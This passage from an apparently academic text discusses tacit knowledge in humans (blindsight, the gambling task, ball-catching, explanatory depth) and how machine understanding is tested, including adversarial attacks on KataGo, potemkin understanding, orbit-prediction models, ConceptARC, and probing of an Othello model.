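H.M. could see the star while he traced it, so his case is weak evidence about whether people can perform well without being conscious of what they are responding to. People with blindsight respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that receives most of its signals from the eyes. Those with damage on the left side report being blind to things on their right, and vice versa.

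Lawrence Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and colleagues described a patient called D.B. in 1974. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, they first asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed in his blind area, and he did only slightly better than chance. He was much more accurate when he pointed with a finger instead. He could also tell an X from an O and horizontal lines from vertical ones well above chance. Weiskrantz recalled in *The Psychologist* that the results surprised D.B.

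G.Y., the patient researchers have studied most, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) reports an experiment in which a spot moved in one of two directions on his blind side. G.Y. pressed one of two keys to indicate the direction, guessing if he had to, and one of two others to indicate whether he had any experience at all of the spot. As the contrast between the spot and its background fell, he reported an experience much less often but still got the direction right. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no experience but still did well.

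Critics suggested that light from the stimulus might be scattering into the part of the eye that still served normal vision. Weiskrantz tested this with the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients could not detect a light that fell entirely on this spot, but they could detect the same light when it fell on the surrounding area, which they also called blind. If they had been relying on scattered light, they should have detected it in both places.

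Weiskrantz also describes an experiment by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig on monkeys with damage on one side of the brain. The monkeys could locate lights on the affected side of their vision very well. The researchers then used the unaffected side to train them to press a "no light" panel when no light had appeared. When a light did appear on the affected side, the monkeys pressed that panel. The wording of a question could not have confused them, but pressing the panel is still a kind of report, and it does not prove that they experienced nothing.

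### How a cautious observer can seem blind

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips argues that blindsight patients do see, but so poorly and strangely that they are unwilling to call it seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how much evidence she requires before reporting it.

Suppose a dot either appears on a screen or does not. Each time, the visual system produces a signal of some strength, which varies because the system is noisy. Without a dot, the average strength is 0, and with a dot it is 2, measured in units of the standard deviation, which is the same in both cases. The observer says "yes" only if the signal is stronger than 3. If the strengths follow the usual bell curve, and *Z* is a value from a standard bell curve, then:

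P("yes" | dot) = P(*Z* > 1) ≈ 0.16

P("yes" | no dot) = P(*Z* > 3) ≈ 0.001.

She therefore misses the dot 84 percent of the time. Now suppose the dot always appears in one of two intervals, and she has to say which. She no longer needs a standard for "yes", since she can just choose the interval with the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2, so:

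P(right interval) = P(*Z* < 2/√2) ≈ 0.92.

A participant looks nearly blind in one task and very capable in the other, although she is shown the same dot in both. This raises what Phillips and Block call the "problem of the criterion". A person who denies seeing something may have had no experience of it, or may have had a faint experience that did not meet her standard for saying she saw it.

Paul Azzopardi and Cowey found that G.Y. was about as cautious as the observer in this example when he had to say whether something had appeared, but showed almost no bias when he had to choose between two intervals. His caution explained the whole difference between the tasks for moving stimuli, but for stationary ones he seemed less sensitive in the yes-or-no task even after they allowed for his caution. They later suggested that G.Y.'s standard for saying "yes" shifted from trial to trial, which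 would make him appear less sensitive than he was. Phillips adopts this suggestion.

Phillips gives a similar explanation of an experiment by Navindra Persaud and Cowey. They asked G.Y. to choose the place where a pattern had *not* appeared. When a high-contrast pattern appeared on his blind side, he wrongly chose its location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as he chose it when they asked him where it was. They concluded that he could not have been conscious of the pattern, or he would have avoided it. Phillips suggests that G.Y. kept choosing the place with the stronger signal unless he was sure he had seen something there, which he almost never was.

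Some patients report more if experimenters ask differently. According to *The nature of blindsight*, certain patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked to report "seeing" it. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first obtained the usual blindsight results with a patient, GR. They then let her grade how clear her experience was, instead of answering only yes or no, and concluded that her success probably reflected severely degraded conscious vision.

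Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi's *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016) compared ways of asking another patient, SL, about her awareness. Phillips takes the results as support. But Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* points out that SL performed at chance on four of five tasks, although she reported some awareness more than half the time. Michel and Lau grant that patients may often sense that something is there, but argue that such a vague experience cannot explain how a patient tells one feature from another, since a patient could sense that something had appeared without knowing whether it was an X or an O.

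Michel and Lau also cite an experiment in which Persaud and others weakened the stimuli on G.Y.'s good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on his good side but only 3 percent on his blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he was not simply more cautious about that side. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely there. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without being able to tell which answers were right.

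Phillips replies that equal accuracy does not imply similar experience. A color-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the light's position, and a driver who cannot recognize shapes can tell from its color. If G.Y.'s experiences on his blind side were very unlike ordinary vision, he might apply a stricter standard there before reporting them. Michel and Lau object that Phillips assumes strange experiences just to account for the reports. They would also expect G.Y. to have learned to use such experiences better after decades of living with them and many years of experiments.

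Some blindsight is probably faint conscious vision, particularly when the stimuli are moving, but the evidence does not settle whether all of it is. Phillips's explanation could be right even for the matched experiment, but there it requires assuming more than that patients are cautious about reporting what they see.

Whichever explanation is right, it is unclear whether blindsight patients know the answers they get right. D.B. thought he was guessing, much like Radford's Jean, who gave correct dates without believing he had learned any. *Evaluative experiences* describes how blindsight has been used against reliabilism, in an argument that resembles the case of Norman the clairvoyant. G.Y. is closer to a chicken-sexer with good records, because his bets show that he trusted his answers as a group.

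Blindsight can also guide action when no one asks the patient to guess. *Unconscious knowledge* cites studies of patients who reached for objects in suitable ways and of one who avoided obstacles while walking through a room. A person who does this can use information about where things are, which satisfies a functional definition of knowledge for that task, even though he could not use that information to describe the room.

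### Choosing well before explaining why

The neuroscientist Antoine Bechara and colleagues looked for something similar in healthy people. In "Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy" (1997), they compared ten healthy participants with six patients who had damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Each player received $2,000 in play money and turned over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in the first two decks won $100, and every card in the others won $50, but some cards also carried a penalty. Over ten cards, the results were:

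| Deck | Winnings | Penalties | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A or B | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C or D | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Nobody told the players any of this. After 20 cards, and then after every ten more, the experimenters asked them what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. They also measured the electrical conductivity of the players' skin, which rises slightly when a person sweats under stress.

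The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat more when about to choose from them, before they could say that anything was wrong with those decks. By about the fiftieth card they had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. By about the eightieth, seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never could, but they also chose well. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals, based on the emotional effects of earlier losses, had guided the players before conscious knowledge did.

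The patients never showed the increase in sweating. Three of the six eventually explained correctly which decks were bad but kept choosing badly. This looks like the reverse dissociation, in which someone can state the right strategy but doesn't follow it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later offered another explanation. In the original game, the bad decks look better at first because their large penalties come later. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, similar patients performed normally. The patients may have had trouble giving up a choice that had once paid off.

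In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the findings about healthy players. They thought the original questions were too vague, since a player asked to tell all she knew about the game might leave out a belief that seemed uncertain or obvious. They asked players to rate each deck from −10 to +10, estimate how much they would win or lose from it on average, and say which deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game.

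When players chose well, they could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. They reported the better strategy even more reliably than they followed it. A player who knew that deck C had given her better results so far could choose well without any theory of how the experimenters had arranged the cards. The first experiment had shown only that people can choose well before they can give a full explanation.

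The better questions may change the knowledge they are meant to measure, because someone who has to rate four decks may start to compare them for the first time. The results therefore do not prove that players had conscious knowledge when nobody was asking. But the original evidence for unconscious knowledge was that people did not mention what they knew, and that evidence disappears if they mention it when asked a more specific question.

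In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two requirements for such experiments. A question about awareness should concern the same information that guides the person's behavior, and it should be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. The broad questions about the card game probably met neither requirement. They called for an explanation of the game, although players could play well with only a rough ranking of the decks, and they provided no easy way to report a slight preference.

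A similar mistake would be to conclude that a baker doesn't know when bread is done because she cannot give its internal temperature. She may judge by the sound the loaf makes when she taps it. To find out whether she can report the cue she uses, a researcher would have to ask about the sound or let her choose between two loaves.

### Catching a ball

Ball-catching provides a better test, because researchers have a good idea of what guides the catcher. Suppose a ball comes straight toward a fielder who is standing exactly where it will land. Ignore air resistance, and treat her eyes as level with the point from which someone hit the ball. Let *v* be the ball's horizontal speed, *T* its total time in the air and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At time *t*, its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) and its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). If *α* is the angle at which she looks up at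 the ball, then:

tan *α* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / [*v*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt* / (2*v*).

The tangent of the angle therefore increases at a constant rate until she catches the ball. If the rate falls, the ball will land in front of her, and if it rises, the ball will go over her head. She can reach the right place by running forward or backward to keep the rate steady, without working out where the ball will land. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found in the 1990s that fielders run in roughly this way.

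In "Implicit Knowledge and Motor Skill" (2010), Reed, McLeod and Dienes asked people how the angle of their gaze changes as they catch a ball. Most could not describe it correctly. Some could not pick the right description from several, even though they had just caught a ball. Some confidently chose a description of gaze movement that would have guaranteed a miss. For example, a person might think that her gaze rises and then falls, as the ball does. But if she had to lower her gaze toward the ground before the ball arrived, the ball would land in front of her.

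This experiment avoids some of the objections to the card game. The questions concerned the angle that guides catchers, and people could choose from a list instead of finding their own words. A confident wrong answer is also more informative than silence, because it shows that the person has a false belief about her own method.

People seldom think about catching in terms of angles, so a skilled fielder may not recognize an unfamiliar description of what she does. She might do better if she watched films of balls shot from a fielder's point of view and had to say which ball she could catch. Success would show that she can consciously recognize the right pattern, though she cannot describe it. It would not show that she was thinking about the pattern while she ran.

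Players also falsely believe that they watch the ball the whole time. Their eyes jump ahead of it one or more times during its flight, a fact that Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson use in an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if Stalnaker is right that the players' movements also express a true belief, that belief does not enable them to explain the method to someone else, as the mechanic can.

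Catchers' nervous systems might simply speed them up or slow them down whenever the image of the ball moves in certain ways, so the equation does not show that catchers have an unconscious theory of tangents. The rule could then be tacit, like the law that an adding circuit follows.

### A wheel that improved over generations

Some things people make are too complicated for any one maker to have designed from scratch. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and others have argued that people can improve such things over generations by copying what works, even if nobody understands why it works. Maxime Derex, Boyd and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a meter long.

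The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide toward the hub or the rim. Two things determined how fast it rolled. Moving all the weights toward the hub makes a wheel easier to turn, just as skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms. Placing some weights farther out than others can also help by shifting the wheel's center of mass, which can give it a better start.

The experimenters arranged participants in 14 chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the last two arrangements the previous person had tried, along with their speeds. To measure understanding, the experimenters showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would roll down faster.

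The wheels became faster from one generation to the next, but later participants did no better on the test of understanding than earlier ones. In another 14 chains, each participant also wrote down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved in these chains too, but the theories did not increase people's overall understanding. They usually covered only one of the two factors. People who received them tended to concentrate on that factor and neglect the other, so an incomplete explanation can make people less likely to try something it doesn't mention.

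François Osiurak and colleagues disagree with this account. They think people use technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects will act on one another, both when they copy a device and when they change it. In their partial replication of the wheel experiment, published in 2021, understanding did increase along with speed. They concluded that copying and technical reasoning work together to improve technology.

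The two experiments therefore differ on whether understanding grows as a wheel improves. Understanding grew in the second experiment, but the wheel might have improved without it. People in the first experiment could still have learned rules about how the wheel works that helped them adjust the arrangements they inherited but did not help them compare the particular wheels in the test.

A fast wheel at the end of a chain is also weak evidence that the last participant has much know-how, because she may have inherited an excellent arrangement and hardly changed it. Researchers could test her know-how by giving her a wheel with weights of different sizes, or a longer track on which a good start matters less, and seeing how quickly she adapts. If she could only copy the old arrangement, she would have little understanding of wheels in the ability sense, even though her original wheel was good.

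### Thinking one can explain

People can also believe they understand something and then find they can't explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in "The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science" (2002). In their first experiment, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks from 1 to 7.

The students then wrote detailed, step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required them to use that understanding, such as how to pick a lock. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices and fell further after the question. When the students later read an expert's explanation, they rated their new understanding higher.

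Rozenblit and Keil found similar results in other groups, and with natural phenomena such as tides as well as devices. They also checked whether people overrate all their knowledge. Ratings fell less for facts such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking cookies. People could therefore judge fairly well whether they could describe how to do something, but not whether they could explain how something works.

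One reason may be that people often have the device in front of them. Someone looking at a bicycle can see which parts touch and work out the rest as she goes, and she may mistake this for already knowing how it works. Gaps in an explanation are also harder to notice than gaps in a list of steps. A person who can't remember what to do after mixing the dough knows at once that a step is missing, but a person who says that the key turns the lock may not notice that she has left out how.

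The ratings measure people's opinion of their own understanding, which could change because they adopt a stricter standard. A student may at first think the question is whether she knows what a zipper does and roughly how. After an experimenter asks for every step, she may think a 5 requires much more. In a related explanation, Adam Alter and colleagues argued in 2010 that people first think of a device in general terms, such as what it is for, and mistake this general understanding for an understanding of the mechanism. On either explanation, the first ratings were a poor guide to what people could explain.

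Some people may understand a mechanism that they can't describe well in writing. Rebecca Lawson partly avoided this problem in 2006 by asking people to complete a drawing of a bicycle and to choose the correct position of the frame, pedals and chain from several pictures. Many made mistakes that would make a bicycle unusable, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would prevent steering. Experienced cyclists did better, but some also made mistakes.

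## Tests of what machines can do

The experienced cyclists who drew unusable bicycles could ride but had a poor idea of how a bicycle works. Language models tend to raise the opposite problem. They can explain almost anything fluently, but only further tests can show whether they can apply what they explain.

A behavioral test measures how often a system succeeds on a sample of tasks. If a machine correctly answers 190 of 200 questions drawn at random from a large collection, it would probably get between 92 and 98 percent of the whole collection right. We can infer much less from this result about how well it would answer questions from other sources.

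Suppose a company builds a program that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in photographs. Foragers supplied the pictures, and they usually photographed edible mushrooms in a basket and poisonous ones where they grew. The company tests the program on 100 photographs of each kind. A basket appears in 95 of the edible photographs and 5 of the poisonous ones, so a program that ignored the mushrooms and looked for a basket would score 95 percent. If a customer then photographed her own mushrooms in a basket, that program would label all of them edible, including any poisonous ones.

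Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. More photographs from the same foragers would not expose it, but a single photograph of a death cap in a basket might. Like Smith's rule about lobed leaves, it is reliable in one place but useless in another. Failure in a new setting does not always reveal a shortcut, though, since even an expert who understands mushrooms might do badly with blurred photographs.

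### The ring of stones

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

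The attacker was weak enough for amateurs to beat. An early version tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, the attacker learned another. It let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo failed to prevent the capture and lost 72 percent of games this way, even when it examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

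In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but when the researchers trained the attacker further, it won up to 92 percent of games with a slight variation of its old trick. Another attacker beat a May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 percent of games, even though KataGo was searching very deeply.

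For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the repaired program, still won 81 percent of games against it at a moderate depth of search. The third repair replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design, but the ring attack beat that version too. The researchers suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

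The original defeats show a gap in KataGo's reliability, but it could still know a great deal about Go. The failed repairs are better evidence that it lacks understanding. A novice who is told why the ring is in danger can defend a larger ring, or one with a different group inside it. The repaired programs had trained against many rings and still lost to slightly different ones. On an ability account of understanding, they understood this particular danger poorly, though they may have understood other parts of the game.

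The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because nobody can play thousands of games against a Go professional who forgets each one as soon as it ends. If someone could, they might find a simple trick that worked every time. But the professional would probably need only one explanation to stop falling for it.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Teachers can test whether a student understands a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this reasoning exact. Let *f* be a person's interpretation of a concept, which sorts possible uses of it into valid and invalid,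 and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which the following holds of every interpretation *f* that people actually have:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Any person who answers all the questions in *S* correctly must then have the concept right. The inference works for a machine only if machines misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise, a machine could answer every question in *S* correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

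Researchers asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce its own examples, and to edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but chose words that did not rhyme when it had to use the scheme. When asked whether those words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

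The models failed 40 percent of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. When judging examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The reported failure rate for judging is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means guessing, which gets half of these questions wrong. The models therefore did much better than chance, but much worse than the definitions they gave would suggest.

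In a separate test, models had to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, did so less than 2 percent of the time. A person with a consistent but mistaken idea of slant rhyme would still accept her own examples, so GPT-4o's failures came partly from lacking a consistent idea of the concept.

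One objection is that a correct definition alone is a poor test of understanding. A teacher might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues also required a model to judge several examples correctly before they counted it as passing. Performance on further examples improved only modestly.

Another difficulty is that they did not give people the same tests. They offer examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. But many students can define iambic pentameter and then write lines that don't scan. People like Ryle's chess player, who could recite maxims and still play badly, are common.

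Some of the failures may also reflect limited access to the sounds of words more than a lack of understanding. A language model receives text in chunks that need not match syllables or sounds. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". A model that knows what a rhyme is might still have trouble telling which words rhyme, as a person deaf from birth might. Limited access to sounds would not explain mistakes in game theory.

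Some tests check whether models can keep track of other people's beliefs. In one standard story, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could answer correctly that she thinks it contains chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and the model still answered as if she could not see the popcorn. The model seems to have learned the usual answer to a famous puzzle.

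But according to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues later found that many errors on such altered stories disappeared when the story stated what the change implied, for instance that someone can see into a transparent bag. In those cases, the models had failed to connect transparency with seeing, and could work out the person's belief once the story made that connection. That is still a failure of understanding, but it has more to do with the physical properties of the bag than with how people form beliefs.

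### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions very accurately without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

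In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a machine that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a network of the kind used in language models on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. If the network had been using something like Newton's law, it should have learned this easily from a few examples.

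The network's forces for our own solar system were poor. On a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers, and they repeated this for five samples. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),

which does not even mention distance. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities as input led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was possible with the right information. The orbit of a light planet reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, but Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two force values from each system on which they tested it.

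They found something similar with networks trained on records of Othello games. The networks' top-ranked moves were legal more than 99 percent of the time. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the reconstructed board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had tracked just enough of the board to choose a legal move.

The orbit network knew, in the functional sense, where planets would go, but it did not understand why. People can fail in a similar way, since Kepler did not understand why in Newton's sense either. But Kepler applied one account to all the planets, while the network behaved as though gravity followed a different law in each sample.

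Part of the problem was how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code. The network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to work out. Liu's team gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some random noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

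They also varied how many past positions a network could use. If *r*ₙ is a planet's position relative to the sun at step *n*, *M* is the sun's mass and Δ*t* is the short time between steps, then Newton's law gives approximately

*r*ₙ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₙ − *r*ₙ₋₁ − *GM* *r*ₙ(Δ*t*)² / |*r*ₙ|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network that can compute the pull therefore needs only two positions to predict the next one. When a network could use only two positions, its internal states tracked the pull almost exactly. With 100 positions, they tracked the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the pull less well.

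Liu and colleagues have shown that other networks of the same type need not fail as the first one did, although they chose the number two because they already knew Newton's physics. Their results also show that prediction scores can mislead. The networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so someone who compared the two kinds of network by their predictions alone would have preferred Kepler's method to Newton's.

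Vafa's team also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times, with the gravitational force at ten of them, and asked it to supply the missing numbers without telling it what the numbers were. Most of the answers were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so this resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it. But many people who learned the law at school would also fail to notice that they needed it.

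### Right answers from unintended rules

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set in which each puzzle tests one idea, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

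In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these tasks to the same three models. OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77 percent of them when the grids were in text form, with a number for each color. People who saw the grids as pictures solved 73 percent. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule they found and compared these rules with the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

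In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was instead to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their color, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, even though the color numbers were arbitrary, but it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In other puzzles, such rules happened to give the right answer. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7 percent of people's.

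A model might state one rule and use another, but in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked, the grid followed from the stated rule. The figure for people is less certain because about 19 percent of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. People also never saw the color numbers, so they could not have based their rules on them.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because any small set of examples fits many rules. The sequence 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, for example, can continue with 41 or 161. People tend to see objects in the grids, and the designers relied on this. A solver who thinks in rows, columns and color numbers may reason well about those. The 27 percent shows that o3 often solved the puzzles differently from people, which matters for predicting how it will handle a new case. It is weaker evidence that o3 didn't understand the rules it found.

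When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of numbers, the scores fell sharply. With tools for analyzing images, o3 produced the right grid only 29 percent of the time but stated the intended rule 40 percent of the time. It sometimes found the rule and still failed, for example by misjudging the size of the grid. A model can therefore score low on a task it understands, just as the pianist who has lost her arms would fail any test at the keyboard.

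The ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. To avoid this problem, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve by the same rule. It tested models that anyone can download, including some from 2026, but not the strongest commercial systems. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the grids. It scored 83 percent on puzzles about finding the center and 33 percent on those about counting. Every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

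The best model solved all ten grids in somewhere between 1 and 63 percent of the puzzles. The share would have been about 63 percent if the model either had the rule or did not, and never made careless errors. It would have been about 1 percent if its successes had been scattered at random (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The model probably found some rules that worked for only some of the grids, but careless errors would have a similar effect, because a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. A solver who had the right rule but slipped on one grid in ten would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

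### When scores rise

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4, on ConceptARC and concluded that it had not developed robust abstraction at a human level. Two years later, o3 scored higher than people when it received the puzzles as text. After that, low scores could no longer serve as proof that language models cannot reason abstractly, and the unintended rules became an argument for that claim instead.

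Scores on the original ARC puzzles rose as well. According to Beger and colleagues, the best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 percent of a private set of 100 puzzles. A preview version of o3 then solved 76 percent of a different set of 100 on its low-effort setting and 88 percent on its high-effort setting. People average 64 percent on a somewhat easier public set. Changing the setting alone raised o3's score by 12 points, so a claim about what a system can do should include the effort setting used.

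A high score shows that a system can do the task, but not that it understands, because passing may be possible without understanding. Suppose that 90 percent of systems that understand a type of puzzle would pass a test, and that 30 percent of systems relying on shortcuts would also pass. A failure then divides the odds that a system understands by seven (0.1/0.7 = 1/7), while a pass only triples them (0.9/0.3 = 3). When a system that failed is improved and then passes, its earlier failure is no longer a reason to doubt that it understands, but the pass is weaker evidence that it does.

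Passing is still weaker evidence of understanding if developers train their systems on thousands of similar puzzles. If 80 percent of the systems relying on shortcuts can then pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a system understands by only about 1.1. This is why researchers keep changing the tests, by making the bag transparent or adding more grids to each puzzle.

New puzzles can again distinguish systems that understand in the ability sense from systems that use shortcuts. They do not help in the same way with subjective comprehension. If an unconscious system like the zombie mechanic would pass as often as a conscious one, passing does not change the probability that a system consciously comprehends.

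## What is found inside machines that perform well

The mushroom program that relies on baskets and a program that relies on the mushrooms themselves can earn the same score on the same photographs. Researchers can try to tell them apart by testing them on new photographs or by examining their internal workings. A neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers until it produces an output. If a program relies on baskets, its activations should differ in some regular way between photographs with and without a basket.

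### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often start with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read one fact from the activations. They run the mushroom program on thousands of photographs, record the activations *h* at one layer, and note which photographs contain a basket. The simplest kind, a linear probe, looks for a list of weights *w* and a number *b* such that

*w* · *h* + *b* > 0

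when there is a basket and not otherwise. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the probe is right 97 percent of the time on new photographs, the activations carry information about baskets.

The program may still not use that information. Its activations might also preserve enough detail for a probe to read the time from a clock in the background, which has nothing to do with how the program sorts mushrooms. Flint's machine that records everything its camera captures is an extreme case. A powerful probe can also do much of the recognition itself. If it could recognize a basket in the raw photograph, it will succeed at any layer that preserves most of the picture. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its success is little evidence of what the original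 network learned.

To find out whether the program uses the information, researchers change the activations and let the program finish. For a photograph with a basket, they can replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *αw*,

where *α* is just large enough to make the probe read "no basket". If the program's answer then changes from "edible" to "poisonous", although the photograph is the same, the state was guiding the answer. This meets Smith's requirement that a stored fact help to cause behavior. Any big enough disturbance might change the answer, so researchers compare the result with that of a random change of the same size. An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information in a second place that they left alone.

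### A board recovered from lists of moves

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues applied both steps to a small language model they had trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The training data contained only lists of moves, each written as the name of a square, and the model learned to predict the next move. Nothing in the data stated the rules or that there was a board.

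After the model trained on about 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times. Another model, trained without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves, still hardly ever broke the rules in those games, so memorization does not explain this accuracy.

A linear probe could not recover the board reliably, but a slightly more complicated one misread fewer than 2 percent of the squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe misread about a quarter of them when trained on a network with random weights. The researchers then used the more complicated probe to change the model's activations as if one disc had the other color, and compared the model's top predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. The predictions contained about 2.7 errors on average without the change and about 0.1 with it. The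 method worked even for boards that cannot arise in play, so the predictions could not have come from memorized games that led to those boards.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 why the linear probe had failed. The model represented which discs belonged to the player about to move, while the probe had been trained to detect which discs were black. A disc that belongs to the player about to move is black on Black's turn and white on White's, and the colours are reversed for the opponent's discs. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, and no weighted sum of one number for whose disc it is and another for whose turn it is can separate black from white in all four cases. A linear probe for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move worked almost perfectly, and researchers could change the model's moves by adding or subtracting that probe's weights.

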